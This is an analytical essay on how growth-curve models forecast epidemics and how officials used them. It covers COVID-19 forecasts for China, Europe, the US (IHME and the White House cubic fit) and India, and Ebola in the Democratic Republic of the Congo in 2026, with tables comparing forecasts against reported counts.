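Researchers forecast the COVID-19 pandemic with the same growth curves they had tried on SARS and Ebola. Doctors in Wuhan, the capital of China's Hubei province, identified the disease in December 2019. The government locked down the city on 23 January 2020, and more than 20 provinces had declared their highest level of health emergency by 25 January. Growth soon slowed, and curves fitted in February came close to the final totals for the provinces outside Hubei. Forecasts made in April for Europe and the United States proved far too low within three months.

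### Three curves that were really one

Roosa, Lee and colleagues submitted *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China* on 10 February 2020. The team included Gerardo Chowell, who had led the logistic forecast for Liberia. They fitted three curves to cumulative confirmed cases from 22 January onwards: the generalised logistic, the Richards and the sub-epidemic model, which adds up overlapping outbreaks. They refitted each curve daily from 5 to 9 February. The table gives K for Hubei, with 95% ranges, from the first two curves, which each model a single outbreak.

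| Data up to | Generalised logistic | Richards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 68,730 (48,730 to 104,110) | 82,180 (50,940 to 139,290) |
| 7 February | 41,700 (39,001 to 44,606) | 43,616 (38,875 to 50,460) |
| 9 February | 38,134 (37,198 to 39,251) | 37,585 (35,974 to 40,128) |

The estimate of K, the final size of the epidemic, roughly halved in four days, and its range became far narrower. By 9 February all three curves gave similar average forecasts, of 37,415 to 38,028 cases in Hubei by 24 February. Roosa and colleagues concluded that the epidemic had reached saturation and that containment was reducing transmission. The claim of saturation was premature even on their own figures, since Hubei's 27,100 cases were only about 71% of K.

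The agreement between the three curves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three were in effect the same logistic curve. Both single-outbreak curves reduce to the plain logistic when their extra parameter is 1, and the fitted values were 0.99 for p and 1.01 for a. The sub-epidemic model also had a p of 1, and its first outbreak, of 37,500 cases, accounted for almost the whole forecast.

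Hubei had reported 64,786 cases by the end of 24 February, according to China Services Info's *Feb 25 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*. Much of the difference from the forecast came from a change in the case definition, which nobody could have predicted from a growth curve. But the forecast was too low under the old definition too. The WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* of 15 February 2020 gives 37,884 laboratory-confirmed cases in Hubei, 1,282 of them new that day. This was already the level forecast for 24 February. The previous day's laboratory total was therefore 36,602, about 2,000 above the five-day forecast, which had missed about a fifth of the new cases.

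The forecast for the rest of China was much more accurate. Roosa and colleagues expected 11,588 to 13,499 cases outside Hubei by 24 February, and the other mainland provinces reported about 12,900. The curves fitted to these provinces did not reduce to a logistic, since p was 0.67 and the Richards a was 0.08, which makes the Richards curve nearly a Gompertz.

### The jump of 12 February

Until 12 February, China confirmed cases only by laboratory test. Hubei then began to count "clinically diagnosed" patients, meaning suspected cases whose lung scans showed pneumonia. Officials wanted these patients to receive standard treatment sooner, according to China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*.

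The WHO's situation report of 13 February records 14,840 new cases in Hubei overnight, of which 13,332 were clinically diagnosed. But across China, new laboratory-confirmed cases fell to 1,820, from 2,022 in the previous day's report. The WHO asked China when the clinically diagnosed cases had occurred, because no one could place them correctly on the epidemic curve without those dates.

In *Estimation of the final size of the second phase of coronavirus epidemic* (2020), Milan Batista of the University of Ljubljana fitted a logistic curve to the Chinese totals every day without adjusting for the change.

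| Data up to | Reported cases | K | Fitted peak in daily cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 11,789 | 17,884 | 30 January |
| 5 February | 28,028 | 44,255 | 4 February |
| 11 February | 44,438 | 50,724 | 5 February |
| 12 February | 59,800 | 70,500 | 8 February |
| 14 February | 66,492 | 99,501 | 11 February |
| 20 February | 75,464 | 84,630 | 9 February |
| 2 March | 80,151 | 80,741 | 9 February |

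The new definition added about 13,000 cases, but K rose by nearly 20,000 in a day and by almost 49,000 in three days. Because a logistic curve cannot jump, the fitting procedure stretched it to get closer to the higher counts, lowering r from 0.286 to 0.192 a day and moving the peak six days later. The curve is symmetric, so a later and higher peak implies many more cases to come. As flatter counts accumulated, this spurious growth gradually disappeared from the fit, and K took more than two weeks to settle.

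K doubled between 11 and 14 February, while laboratory-confirmed cases were slowing. An official who judged containment by whether K was rising would have concluded that it was failing.

One fix would be to revise the older counts to match the broader case definition. Adding clinically diagnosed cases raised China's total on 13 February by 29%. If the broader definition had added the same share every day from the start, K, the forecast final number of cases, would have been 29% higher than the 11 February estimate, at about 65,000, and the fitted peak date would not have moved. This forecast would have avoided the overshoot but would still have been much too low. Batista's K had been rising every day before the jump, and from 31 January to 5 February each new fit put the peak on the day before the data ended.

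Most researchers avoided the problem instead. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* notes that earlier model fits usually stopped before 13 February. In their next paper, *Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China* (2020), Roosa and colleagues declined to fit Hubei and switched from cumulative totals to daily new cases. They warned that an earlier change of case definition, around 6 February, might explain part of the slowdown in those two provinces as well, so they directed readers to the sub-epidemic model, which allowed for another small wave.

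In Zhejiang, that model forecast an average of 1,499 cases by 23 February, while the lowest of the three forecasts was 1,189. On 26 February, the WHO (2020) reported 1,205 cases in total and no new cases that day. The caution was reasonable given the state of the data, but the simpler curves were more accurate.

### A world total that was really China's

Batista's best-known estimate came from *Estimation of the final size of the COVID-19 epidemic*, which appeared in February and was revised on the 28th. It used worldwide counts to estimate a final size of about 83,700 cases, plus or minus 1,300. A simple transmission model gave 84,500.

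Batista also used a formula called the Shanks transformation to estimate the limit of the successive values of K. The formula assumes that each revision of K is a constant fraction of the one before. For example, Batista's later table for China gives K as 82,810, 82,149 and 81,677 on three consecutive days. K fell by 661 and then by 472, which is about 0.71 times as much. If that ratio held, further falls would total about 1,180 and K would approach about 80,500, which China's count had passed by 7 March. Batista warned that no natural law lies behind the method. Like Farr's constant second ratio, it extends a pattern in recent numbers without a reason to expect the pattern to last.

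The forecast of 83,700 cases for China was very accurate. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* reports that the country had recorded 82,901 cases by 10 May. But most of those cases had already occurred when Batista revised the paper. The same study tested a transmission model on a harder task, fitting it only to data up to 4 February. The model estimated 58,415 cases, with a 95% range of 42,516 to 133,083, while Batista's logistic K on that date was 38,706. The transmission model's central estimate was still much too low, but its range was wide enough to include the actual total.

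Batista's estimate of 83,700 cases was useless as a forecast for the world. About 99% of reported cases up to 20 February were Chinese, so the curve followed China's decline and was barely affected by the epidemics starting elsewhere. On 15 February the WHO counted 526 cases outside China. Doubling that number would have raised the world total by about 1%, less than the estimate's error range. The 1990 AIDS forecast had gone wrong in a similar way because older epidemics that were levelling off hid newer ones that were growing.

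Batista soon recognised the mistake and added a postscript to the February paper, limiting the forecast to China and describing the method as inapplicable early in an epidemic. The March paper treats China, South Korea and the rest of the world separately. For South Korea, the forecast final number of cases (K) rose from 1,105 on 24 February to 17,145 on 29 February, fell to 7,214 on 2 March and reached about 7,900 on 11 March. The country exceeded that last forecast, with about 10,700 cases by late April, because daily cases declined with a long tail that a logistic curve does not have. For the rest of the world, the paper gives forecasts of about 15,000 and 90,000 cases in different passages, both of which Batista described as unreliable. The worldwide total passed 2.8 million in April.

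### The phases of China's epidemic

Wu, Darcet and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak*, made a much larger comparison, covering 29 Chinese provinces and 33 other countries and regions. They left out Hubei because of its changing definitions and early under-reporting. For the provinces they relied mainly on a generalised Richards curve, which combines the extra parameters of the generalised logistic and the Richards:

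C' = rC^p(1 - (C/K)^a)

They divided the epidemic outside Hubei into four phases.

| Phase | Dates in 2020 | Daily growth of the total | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early outbreak | 19–24 January | 50% to over 100% | Few measures before 20 January |
| Fast growth | 25 January–1 February | Falling from 50% to just over 10% | Wuhan locked down, highest emergency level in most provinces |
| Slow growth | 2–14 February | Falling from 10% to 1% or 2% | Strict measures continue, though most provinces let work resume around 10 February |
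| End | 15 February–8 March | Below 1% in most provinces | Strict measures continue |

From 25 January to 14 February, the logarithm of the growth rate fell by a nearly constant 0.157 a day, so the growth rate halved every four and a half days. This steady exponential decline in the growth rate is the pattern of a Gompertz curve. After 14 February, the logarithm fell faster, by 0.277 a day.

By mid-February, the choice between the two decay rates made little difference to the forecast. The provinces outside Hubei had about 12,100 cases, growing by about 1.8% a day. A Gompertz curve extended from there gives a final total (K) of about 13,600 with the slower decay and about 12,900 with the faster one. The reported total on 10 March was 13,172. In late January, when cases were growing by 50% a day, the same two rates would have given totals that differed by a factor of four. Wu and colleagues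 also found, in their own refits, that forecasts made before the peak in daily cases varied very widely and tended to be too high, and that the range narrowed sharply after the peak.

The link between the phases and containment rests mainly on a comparison of dates. Zhejiang was the first province to declare the highest emergency level, on 23 January, and some of its cities closed off all their villages. Its growth rate then decayed at 0.223 a day, faster than that of any other badly affected province, and its daily cases peaked on 31 January. This fits the claim that early, strict measures worked.

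But the curve's parameters do not support such comparisons consistently. Wu and colleagues treated a value of *a* above 1, which makes the decline faster than logistic, as a sign of success. Zhejiang was an example of strong control based on the same case counts, yet its value was only 0.19, which they attributed to its dense and mobile population.

The fits also could not separate the effect of one measure from that of another. Most provinces acted within a few days of each other and of the Wuhan lockdown. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a province's total cases and the volume of travel to it from Hubei, with travel from Wuhan given extra weight. Stopping that travel would have slowed the growth of reported cases in every province, even one whose local measures did nothing. The curves would have bent in much the same way whether the main cause was the travel ban, local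 quarantines or people staying at home out of fear.

### Scenarios for Europe and the United States

For other countries, Wu and colleagues built three scenarios from four growth curves that gave different forecasts. Three of the curves, the logistic, generalised logistic and generalised Richards, level off at a ceiling, K. The "positive" scenario used the curve with the second-lowest K, and the "medium" scenario used the curve with the highest. The "negative" scenario used the fourth curve, generalised growth, which has no ceiling.

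The label "medium" is misleading because it refers to the largest total that any of the levelling curves produced. Wu and colleagues stated that both finite scenarios could greatly underestimate K and were better treated as lower bounds. An official who saw only the labels would have taken the medium figure as the most likely outcome.

An earlier version of the study, *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak in 29 provinces* (2020), forecast total cases from data up to 24 April. Its medium scenario projected 1.83 million cases in Europe (80% range 1.70 to 1.97 million) and 1.26 million in the United States (1.12 to 1.39 million). By 24 July, Europe had reported 3.06 million and the United States 4.03 million. The US forecast implied about 390,000 more cases after 24 April, but the country reported about eight times that many in the next three months.

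The next table compares both scenarios with the July counts, in reported cases per million people. The scenario figures are the April count divided by the share of the epidemic assumed to be complete under each curve.

| | 24 April | Positive scenario, final | Medium scenario, final | 24 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,690 | 2,300 | 2,450 | 4,100 |
| United States | 2,660 | 3,640 | 3,850 | 12,300 |
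| Sweden | 1,650 | 3,430 | 3,750 | 7,740 |
| Russia | 430 | 720 | 810 | 5,500 |
| Brazil | 240 | 830 | 1,920 | 10,900 |

All ten finite scenarios were too low. Wu and colleagues had flagged the projections for Sweden, Russia and Brazil as highly uncertain, so those failures are less surprising. The American case is worse because the two scenarios differed by only about 6%, while the July count was more than three times either of them. Wider testing may account for some of the later cases, but the United States also had a real second wave. All the curves were based on the assumption that the slowdown would continue, so the spread between them reflected only differences in how they extended it.

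Choosing the best-fitting curve would not have helped either. In April, the generalised Richards curve had the highest R² for both regions, and it already allowed for a long, slow decline. The generalised growth curve had the lowest R², but it was the only one of the four in which cases could keep rising without limit.

The forecasts failed largely because the conditions behind the slowdown changed. Western European countries began easing their lockdowns in late April. The United States reopened from May, and its daily growth rate later rose from about 1% to 2%. Europe's total also combined countries at different stages, so falling cases in the west offset rising cases in Russia and other eastern countries. Officials in Washington and Delhi were relying on other curves that forecast an early end. Wu and colleagues stopped publishing their regular forecasts after 3 July, explaining that the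 epidemics had entered second waves, which their models could not represent.

### Why the curves worked in China

Roosa and colleagues had assumed that current measures would continue, and in China they largely did. Transmission models, which estimate R directly, also indicate that the slowdown was real, not just an effect of reporting. *Risk estimation and prediction of the transmission of coronavirus disease-2019 (COVID-19)* puts R below one outside Hubei from 31 January, and *Transmission patterns of COVID-19 in the mainland of China* puts it below one for the whole mainland from 5 February. By the time the successful forecasts appeared, the measures had already slowed transmission, as assumed in the forecasts, and the authorities only had to keep them in place.

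That is a reason to trust the forecast while the measures last, but not a reason to lift them. Batista's logistic curve put China's epidemic at 95% of its final size on 24 February. The second of those transmission models suggests that relaxing isolation from that day might have caused a second peak.

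## COVID-19 in the United States and India: forecasts of an early end

In April 2020, officials in Washington and Delhi had forecast curves that fell almost to zero within weeks. Both governments were under pressure to lift restrictions, so forecasts of an early end were welcome. The most influential American forecast came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME forecast deaths instead of cases because testing varied too much between places for case counts to be comparable.

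### A bell curve with Wuhan's decline

For each state, IHME fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths per head:

D = (p/2)(1 + erf(c(t - t₀)))

Here erf is the error function, which adds up the area under a normal curve. Cumulative deaths level off at p, as cases do at K. Daily deaths peak on day t₀, and c sets how sharply they rise and fall. The decline mirrors the rise, as it does under Farr's law.

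In late March only 27 states had enough deaths to include, and their peaks were still ahead, so IHME used data from other places to estimate the decline. For each place, it counted the days from an early threshold of 0.31 deaths per million people to the start of four measures: school closures, business closures, stay-at-home advice and severe travel limits. A day with one measure in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as about 0.33, and a day with three or four as zero. In the model, a slower response led to a later peak or a higher death total. IHME estimated the size of that effect mainly from Wuhan, the only place in the data where deaths had both risen and fallen back. It also assumed that every state would adopt the remaining measures within a week and keep them throughout the epidemic.

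According to TribLive, the model forecast at the end of March that the US would have more than 82,000 deaths by early August, with a peak of 2,271 a day on 15 April. A single bell curve with that total and peak has a standard deviation of about 14 days. Daily deaths on it fall to about 1,400 two weeks after the peak, 340 after four weeks and 30 after six, and drop below ten around 1 June. IHME's own forecast, which added up separate curves for the states, had deaths dropping below ten a day between 31 May and 6 June. The forecast end came early because the curve was symmetric, so deaths that had climbed from almost nothing in about six weeks had to fall back in about the same time.

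| Forecast made | US deaths by about the start of August |
|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 (95% range 38,242 to 162,106) |
| Second week of April | About 60,000 |
| Late April | A little over 70,000 |
| Early May | 134,475 |
| Mid-May | 147,000 |

The real decline was much slower. On 12 May, White House adviser Kevin Hassett put the death toll at 80,000 in a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *Reopening the Coronavirus-Closed Economy Principles and Tradeoffs* (2020). The country had almost reached the March forecast's August total with nearly three months to go. The toll was 139,186 by 18 July, according to Star Tribune's *Inside the Trump administration's rush to abandon leadership role on the virus* (2020), and about 156,000 by 4 August. The August figure was nearly twice the March forecast's central estimate and more than two and a half times the lowest April forecast, though still just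 inside the March forecast's very wide range.

The forecast nearly doubled in early May because IHME changed the model. The new version linked the death curves to a transmission model, in which contact between people could increase again. Hassett explained that the original had assumed people would keep sheltering at home. In *Reopening Too Soon Will Have Steep Economic Costs*, Congress's Joint Economic Committee called the higher total a direct result of states easing their rules. Reopening is probably only part of the explanation. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) found that from 17 April to the end of the month, more people were dying in the typical state than the model had predicted a day earlier. Few states had reopened by then, so the fitted decline was already too steep.

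### How good the error ranges were

In mid-April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected in *Caution Warranted* that the IHME model had "no epidemiologic basis". Joseph Lewnard had led the Montserrado projection for Ebola, which had erred in the opposite direction. Their main argument was that American states were unlikely to match the decline in Hubei's death curve, the most complete available, because China had imposed stricter measures than other countries and had done so after only 17 deaths. They also noted that the forecasts were unstable. The projected total for New York rose by about half between 27 and 30 March, from 10,243 deaths to 15,546. They agreed with IHME that hospitals might run short of beds and that distancing had to continue, and they thought the model might be reliable over short periods.

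Marchant and colleagues compared each state's reported deaths with the 95% range IHME had published the day before. If the ranges had been right, about 5% of states would have fallen outside them.

| Date | Deaths below the range | Within the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| 31 March | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| 1 April | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 2 April | 29% | 49% | 22% |
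| 17 April | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 May | 47% | 45% | 8% |

On each of the first four days, between 51% and 76% of states reported death counts outside IHME's 95% range. Some of this was probably reporting noise. 30 March was a Monday, when weekend delays tend to lower the count, and the errors switched direction the next day. IHME's ranges also appear to have covered uncertainty about the curve but not ordinary daily scatter. If a state's expected count is four deaths a day, it will report two or fewer, or six or more, on nearly half of all days by chance alone. The misses are therefore stronger evidence against the published ranges than against the curve, but a hospital planner who took a 95% range at face value would still have been misled.

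Reported deaths fell within the forecast ranges far more often in the April revisions, but mainly because IHME had widened the ranges. The central forecasts were no more accurate. The May version narrowed the ranges again. Three days ahead, only 23% of states had death counts within them, and 71% had counts below them. That version overstated deaths for the next few days but understated the August total.

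Marchant and colleagues described the early forecasts for New York as consistently accurate, but looked only a few days ahead. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) looked one to fourteen days ahead and found that the actual figure fell outside the 95% range for 45.7% of the predictions made for New York State from 24 to 31 March.

In April, IHME professor Theo Vos defended the curve shape the institute had taken from other countries, telling KQED that IHME was "becoming more confident" in it. IHME added periods of partial easing to the model on 17 April, according to Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Updated COVID-19 peak dates, state by state* reports that IHME advised decision-makers to consult several models.

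The philosopher Andrew Schroeder (2021) later offered a different defence in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, arguing that critics mistook a scenario projection for a forecast. This is a reasonable defence of the August total, because IHME had stated clearly that it assumed continued distancing, although IHME itself called its numbers forecasts. It does not explain the one-day-ahead errors, since distancing rules hardly changed from one day to the next. It also makes the numbers a poor guide to reopening, because reopening would end the distancing they assumed.

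### The White House and the IHME model

The White House first used the projections to justify keeping restrictions. On 29 March President Trump extended the federal distancing guidelines to 30 April. In the White House (2020) transcript of the briefing, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the coronavirus task force, said that her team had reviewed 12 models and then built its own estimate from reported cases, and that IHME had "ended up at the same numbers". Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said that the possible number of cases "played a role in our decision" not to pull back too early. These statements are direct evidence that the projections influenced the decision, but much of the influence came from other models. Trump repeatedly cited an estimate of 2.2 million deaths if the country did nothing, a scenario that IHME's projections did not include.

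Two days later Birx told reporters that IHME's model gave the most detail on the timing of the epidemic. "But this model assumes full mitigation," she added, according to the White House (2020) transcript.

That condition seems to have mattered less in April. The New York Times' *Inside Trump's Failure* (2020), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen officials, reports that a small group under the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, met daily to decide how much longer the lockdown should last. One of the group's main questions was whether the virus had peaked. Birx and Hassett were optimistic. Birx relied heavily on the IHME model and told colleagues that the United States would follow Italy, where cases were falling steadily.

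On 16 April Trump announced guidelines for reopening and told governors, "You're going to call your own shots." IHME's director, Christopher Murray, told the newspaper that his team had made clear that distancing mandates had to stay in place, and that officials first began asking around 22 April what would happen if the mandates were lifted. If Murray's date is right, the White House handed the decision to the states about a week before it asked IHME about the consequences.

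Some evidence suggests that the model had less influence. A task force official told The New York Times that Birx had used it only in a limited way and that the White House relied on "real data, not modeled data". The guidelines partly support this, since their criteria for states were 14-day declines in symptoms and in either cases or the share of positive tests, along with enough hospital capacity, and none of these is a forecast. Trump also had other reasons to reopen, including rising unemployment claims, poor polling and pressure from Republican governors. The model probably made it easier to believe that reopening was safe, but it is much less clear that the decision would have been different without it.

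In the Brookings webinar, Hassett suggested that a governor considering reopening might ask whether IHME's "worst case scenario" would exceed the state's intensive care capacity. Jewell and colleagues had warned against this reading a month earlier. The top of IHME's original range was the worst outcome with distancing in force, so a governor could not use it to tell whether hospitals would cope without distancing. The May revision partly fixed this, but several states had begun to reopen by then.

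### The cubic fit

Hassett had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, the economists who advise the president, and was working with it again at the White House. On 5 May the council published a chart of daily deaths with several IHME forecasts and its own curve, labelled a cubic fit. That curve fell to about zero by 15 May, according to Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020).

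A cubic is a polynomial whose highest term is t³. It can follow a rise and the start of a fall, but it isn't based on how epidemics behave. Suppose a cubic starts flat at zero and peaks at 2,000 deaths a day after 40 days. It returns to zero 20 days later, twice as fast as it rose, and ten days after that it gives about minus 3,100 deaths a day. A logistic or bell curve stays above zero. The cubic's extrapolation depends almost entirely on how the last few counts bend.

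In its tweet, which Balloon Juice quotes in full, the council called the curve "a curve-fitting exercise to summarize COVID-19's observed trajectory". A week later, Hassett told the webinar that the curve only smoothed out irregular reporting around weekends and was "never, ever presented to anyone as a forecast". Smoothing such data is sensible, but summarising past counts does not require extending the line ten days beyond them, and a reader could hardly avoid seeing that extension as a prediction.

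*34 Days of Indecision, Panic, Confusion, Politics Inside the White House* (Ravitch, 2020) reproduces a Washington Post report on a model that Hassett's team had built privately. Six people briefed on the model said that many White House aides took it to mean that deaths would peak in mid-April and then drop substantially, with far fewer deaths than first expected. Hassett denied ever projecting the number of deaths, and said in a webinar that someone outside the team had mischaracterised a chart to the newspaper.

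According to a news report quoted in Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020), White House officials had been relying on the IHME model and Hassett's "cubic model" to decide on reopening. This is the most direct claim that the forecasts influenced policy, but no named official confirmed it. The guidelines came out nearly three weeks before the chart was published, so any influence on them must have come from earlier versions that circulated inside the White House.

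Hassett also told the webinar that IHME's late-March forecast of deaths had "really nailed it". The New York Times reports that when he compared the model's predictions with what had happened three weeks later, some were accurate and others were not. About 59,000 more Americans died of COVID-19 between 12 May and 18 July, an average of nearly 900 a day. The cubic and IHME's original curve both had deaths at or near zero over that period.

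### India's chart of 24 April 2020

India had been under a national lockdown for a month when V. K. Paul, a member of the government policy institute NITI Aayog, showed reporters a chart of the epidemic's expected course. According to The Hindu, the chart projected that daily new cases would peak at a little above 1,500 from 3 May, fall to 1,000 by 12 May and reach zero by 16 May. LatestLY's *When Will Coronavirus End in India?* reported 1,752 new cases on the day of the briefing, a record and already more than the forecast peak.

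Officials disclosed very little about the method. FactChecker's *Claim* (2020) quotes Paul telling reporters that "the mathematical model indicates the flattening of the curve". The curve may have been a polynomial, like the American cubic, but this is only an inference from its shape at the reported points. A bell curve that peaks at 1,500 on 3 May and passes through 1,000 on 12 May still gives about 640 cases on 16 May, whereas a parabola through the same two points reaches zero around 18 May, close to the date on the chart.

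A fall from 1,000 new cases to none in four days was not plausible, whatever the formula, because people who had caught the virus in early May would still have been falling ill and getting test results. The Hindu reported the day after the briefing that members of Paul's committee disagreed with the assessment.

Other officials were also optimistic. Firstpost's *India's coronavirus numbers continue to defy experts' projections* quotes the chief executive of NITI Aayog describing growth as "linear but non-exponential". Linear growth is better than exponential growth, but a total rising in a straight line implies an R near one, which does not suggest that the epidemic is about to end.

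India recorded 3,970 new cases on 16 May. On 22 May Paul said that the government had never claimed cases would reach zero by a particular date and that the word "zero" did not appear on the graph. He apologised for the misconception, as Business Standard's *Never said coronavirus cases will be zero by particular date* (2020) reported. The denial is weak, because a curve that touches the axis on a given date shows zero cases on that date, whether or not the word appears.

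The government showed the chart to defend the lockdown, and LatestLY reported that the forecast depended on the lockdown lasting until 16 May. The government then extended the lockdown by two weeks, from 3 May to 17 May, one day after the forecast curve reached zero. The Wire's *While Cases Rise, NITI Aayog Member Makes Fishy Claim About 'Numbers Stabilising'* covers an interview in which Paul explained the extension and said that cases should stabilise at any time. An official may have chosen the end date with the curve in mind, but there is no documentary evidence of this, and two-week extensions are common.

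After the criticism, the government shifted from predicting when the epidemic would end to estimating what the lockdown had achieved. According to IndiaSpend's *Govt says lockdown averted 78,000 deaths* (2020), it published five sets of estimates, the first of which was that the lockdown had prevented 1.4 to 2.9 million cases and 37,000 to 78,000 deaths by 15 May.

### India's national model of October 2020

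The next official forecast was far more careful. A government-appointed committee led by the engineer M. Vidyasagar presented it on 18 October, about a month after daily cases had peaked. Vidyasagar, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *National Supermodel of COVID-19 with Projections*, expected 10.6 million symptomatic infections in total, with very few still active by the end of February 2021. By 18 October, India had reported about 7.5 million cases, according to Tandon (2020), in *India can control Covid-19 by early 2021 with current safety protocols*.

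This was a transmission model, not a growth curve. It divided the population into people who would develop symptoms if infected and people who would not. Both groups caught the virus at the same rate, β, and stopped being infectious at the same rate, γ. Adding the two groups gives the simplest transmission model, with symptomatic cases as a fixed share, ε, of all infections.

The forecast depended heavily on ε. If ε is very small, most infections go unnoticed, many people are already immune, and cases fall because the virus is running out of people to infect. If ε is larger, fewer people are immune, and people's precautions must be causing the fall. Case counts alone can't easily separate these explanations, but only the first makes it reasonably safe to relax precautions. The committee's model implied that 30% of Indians had antibodies in October, or more than 50 infections for each reported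 case. The model also put the figure at about 14% for late August, and the committee kept that estimate although the same slide showed that a national survey had found about 7%.

Even 30% immunity gives limited protection. It multiplies R by 0.7, so precautions that would hold R at 1.4 in a population with no immunity would instead hold it just under one. If contacts then returned to a level that would give an R of 2.5 without immunity, R would rise to 1.75 and cases would climb quickly.

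The slides show what the committee expected under different levels of precaution.

| Precautions from October 2020 | Total symptomatic infections |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6 million |
| Reduced | 13.7 million |
| Current | 10.5 million |
| Strong | 9.2 million |
| Stronger | 8.3 million |

The committee said that the peak had passed "only if sufficient protective measures continue". It warned that winter, festivals and laxity could produce 2.6 million active infections within a month. According to India TV's *COVID-19 peak over, can be controlled by February 2021* (2020), the forecast also assumed that the government would not relax activities further. Yet the slides call lockdowns "undesirable" and advise that all activities can resume if people follow safety protocols. These positions are hard to reconcile because reopening schools or markets increases contact even among people in masks,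 and the model combined both effects in a single rate, β.

The committee later became more confident. In an interview after the festival season, reposted as *India's inefficiency helped*, committee member Manindra Agrawal said that about 60% of Indians had already been infected and that the country should not expect another national peak. At the October ratio of 7.5 million reported cases to 30% of the population, the full 10.6 million would correspond to about 42%. To reach 60%, the committee must have raised its estimate of how many infections went unreported.

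By the end of February 2021, the October forecast's end date, India had reported about 11 million cases, close to the number forecast. A second wave then began, and at its height in early May India reported more than 400,000 new cases a day. During the wave, Vidyasagar told ThePrint that there would still be about 150,000 new cases a day at the end of May.

People had relaxed their precautions, so the committee's condition no longer held, but that cannot explain the whole error. India's total passed 20 million in early May, exceeding the 17.6 million forecast for no precautions. A more transmissible variant, Delta, was spreading by then, and the committee had probably also overestimated immunity. As in Toronto in 2003, a good forecast of the first wave's total did not indicate what would follow.

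### Influence and coincidence

The forecasts in both countries assumed that people would keep taking precautions, yet each could be used to argue that fewer precautions were needed. Officials used them this way to varying degrees.

The clearest record of a forecast affecting policy is from Washington on 29 March, when a forecast was used to support longer restrictions. The evidence about the American turn towards reopening in mid-April is press reporting, much of it from unnamed officials, and the White House disputed parts of it. The reporting is detailed and comes from two newspapers, so it is good evidence that optimistic curves shaped opinion inside the White House, but it is weaker evidence that they changed the decision.

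State governments made most of the important decisions. Baqaee (2020) notes that R had dropped to one or less in nearly all states before they began to relax restrictions, which some did in late April and others as late as June. Governors could therefore point to real declines without using a forecast. By 25 June weekly cases were rising nationally, especially outside the Northeast. The New York Times found some of the worst surges in states such as Arizona and Texas, which had reopened before meeting the federal criteria.

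Hassett told the Brookings webinar that differences between state orders had little correlation with how much people kept their distance, and that federal advice seemed to affect behaviour almost regardless of what governors did. If he was right, a White House message that the worst was over could have weakened distancing even where the rules stayed the same, undermining the assumption behind IHME's curve.

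In India, the April chart accompanied a longer lockdown, so there is no good case that it caused an early relaxation. In the October slides, however, an official committee used its forecast to recommend resuming activities. India had been lifting restrictions since May, so the committee was endorsing a policy already under way.

Indian officials also had better information about the risk of relaxing. The committee's slides showed that total infections could be about two thirds higher if people abandoned their precautions, though that estimate proved too low. IHME's original model contained no comparable scenario, so an American official reading its forecast in early April would have seen only deaths falling to almost nothing by June.

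## Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026

The Congolese health ministry declared an Ebola epidemic on 15 May 2026, after laboratory tests confirmed Bundibugyo virus in Ituri, a province in the north-east. Bundibugyo is a rarer relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic, and it has no licensed vaccine or drug. Laboratories at first tested mainly for the more common virus. ABC News' *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau* (2026) lists this among the reasons the epidemic grew so large. By 4 December the government had confirmed 12,668 cases and 6,289 deaths, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak eases in parts of DR Congo, but insecurity threatens containment* (2026). Only the West African epidemic, with about 28,000 cases, has been larger.

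As in India in 2020, officials announced that the worst was over while the disease was still spreading, and researchers fitted curves that levelled off far too early. This time, the researchers also published a much higher scenario alongside the curves and warned readers not to treat any of them as a reliable forecast.

The table gives the government's totals of laboratory-confirmed cases and the average daily rise since the previous row.

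| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | New cases a day since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 1,406 | |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 48 |
| 9 August | 4,381 | 89 |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 87 |
| 15 September | 7,404 | 79 |
| 12 October | 9,144 | 64 |
| 24 November | 12,021 | 67 |
| 4 December | 12,668 | 65 |

Daily cases almost doubled between early July and early August, then fell by more than a quarter by early October. They stayed at about 65 a day for the next two months.

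### Three scenarios from the same reports

Mwenebitu and colleagues had 53 of the government's first 61 daily situation reports on the epidemic. They took 21 cumulative case totals from these, rising from 8 in mid-May to 2,073 on 14 July, and fitted four curves to them. The next table ranks the fits by root mean square error, roughly the typical gap between the curve and a reported total. The last row is a variant they tried and set aside.

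| Curve | Typical error, in cases | K |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 34.1 | 3,512 |
| Richards, with a at least 0.01 | 34.4 | 3,486 |
| Logistic | 55.9 | 2,435 |
| Exponential | 128.0 | None |
| Richards, with no limit on a | 18.9 | Above 24,000 |

The Gompertz curve scored 20.7 points better than the logistic on a version of the AIC for small samples, which corresponds to odds of about 32,000 to 1 in its favor. Using running totals greatly exaggerates these odds, as it did with the British COVID-19 data.

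The variant in the last row is more informative than the ranking. The Richards curve approaches a Gompertz curve as a nears 0 and has an even longer tail when a is negative. Mwenebitu and colleagues required a to be at least 0.01 because they considered lower values biologically implausible, and the fitted value was 0.01. Without the limit, the fitted value was about -0.66, the error fell by almost half, and K, the estimated final size, rose to about seven times the Gompertz value. They concluded that they could not identify the epidemic's final size from the reports.

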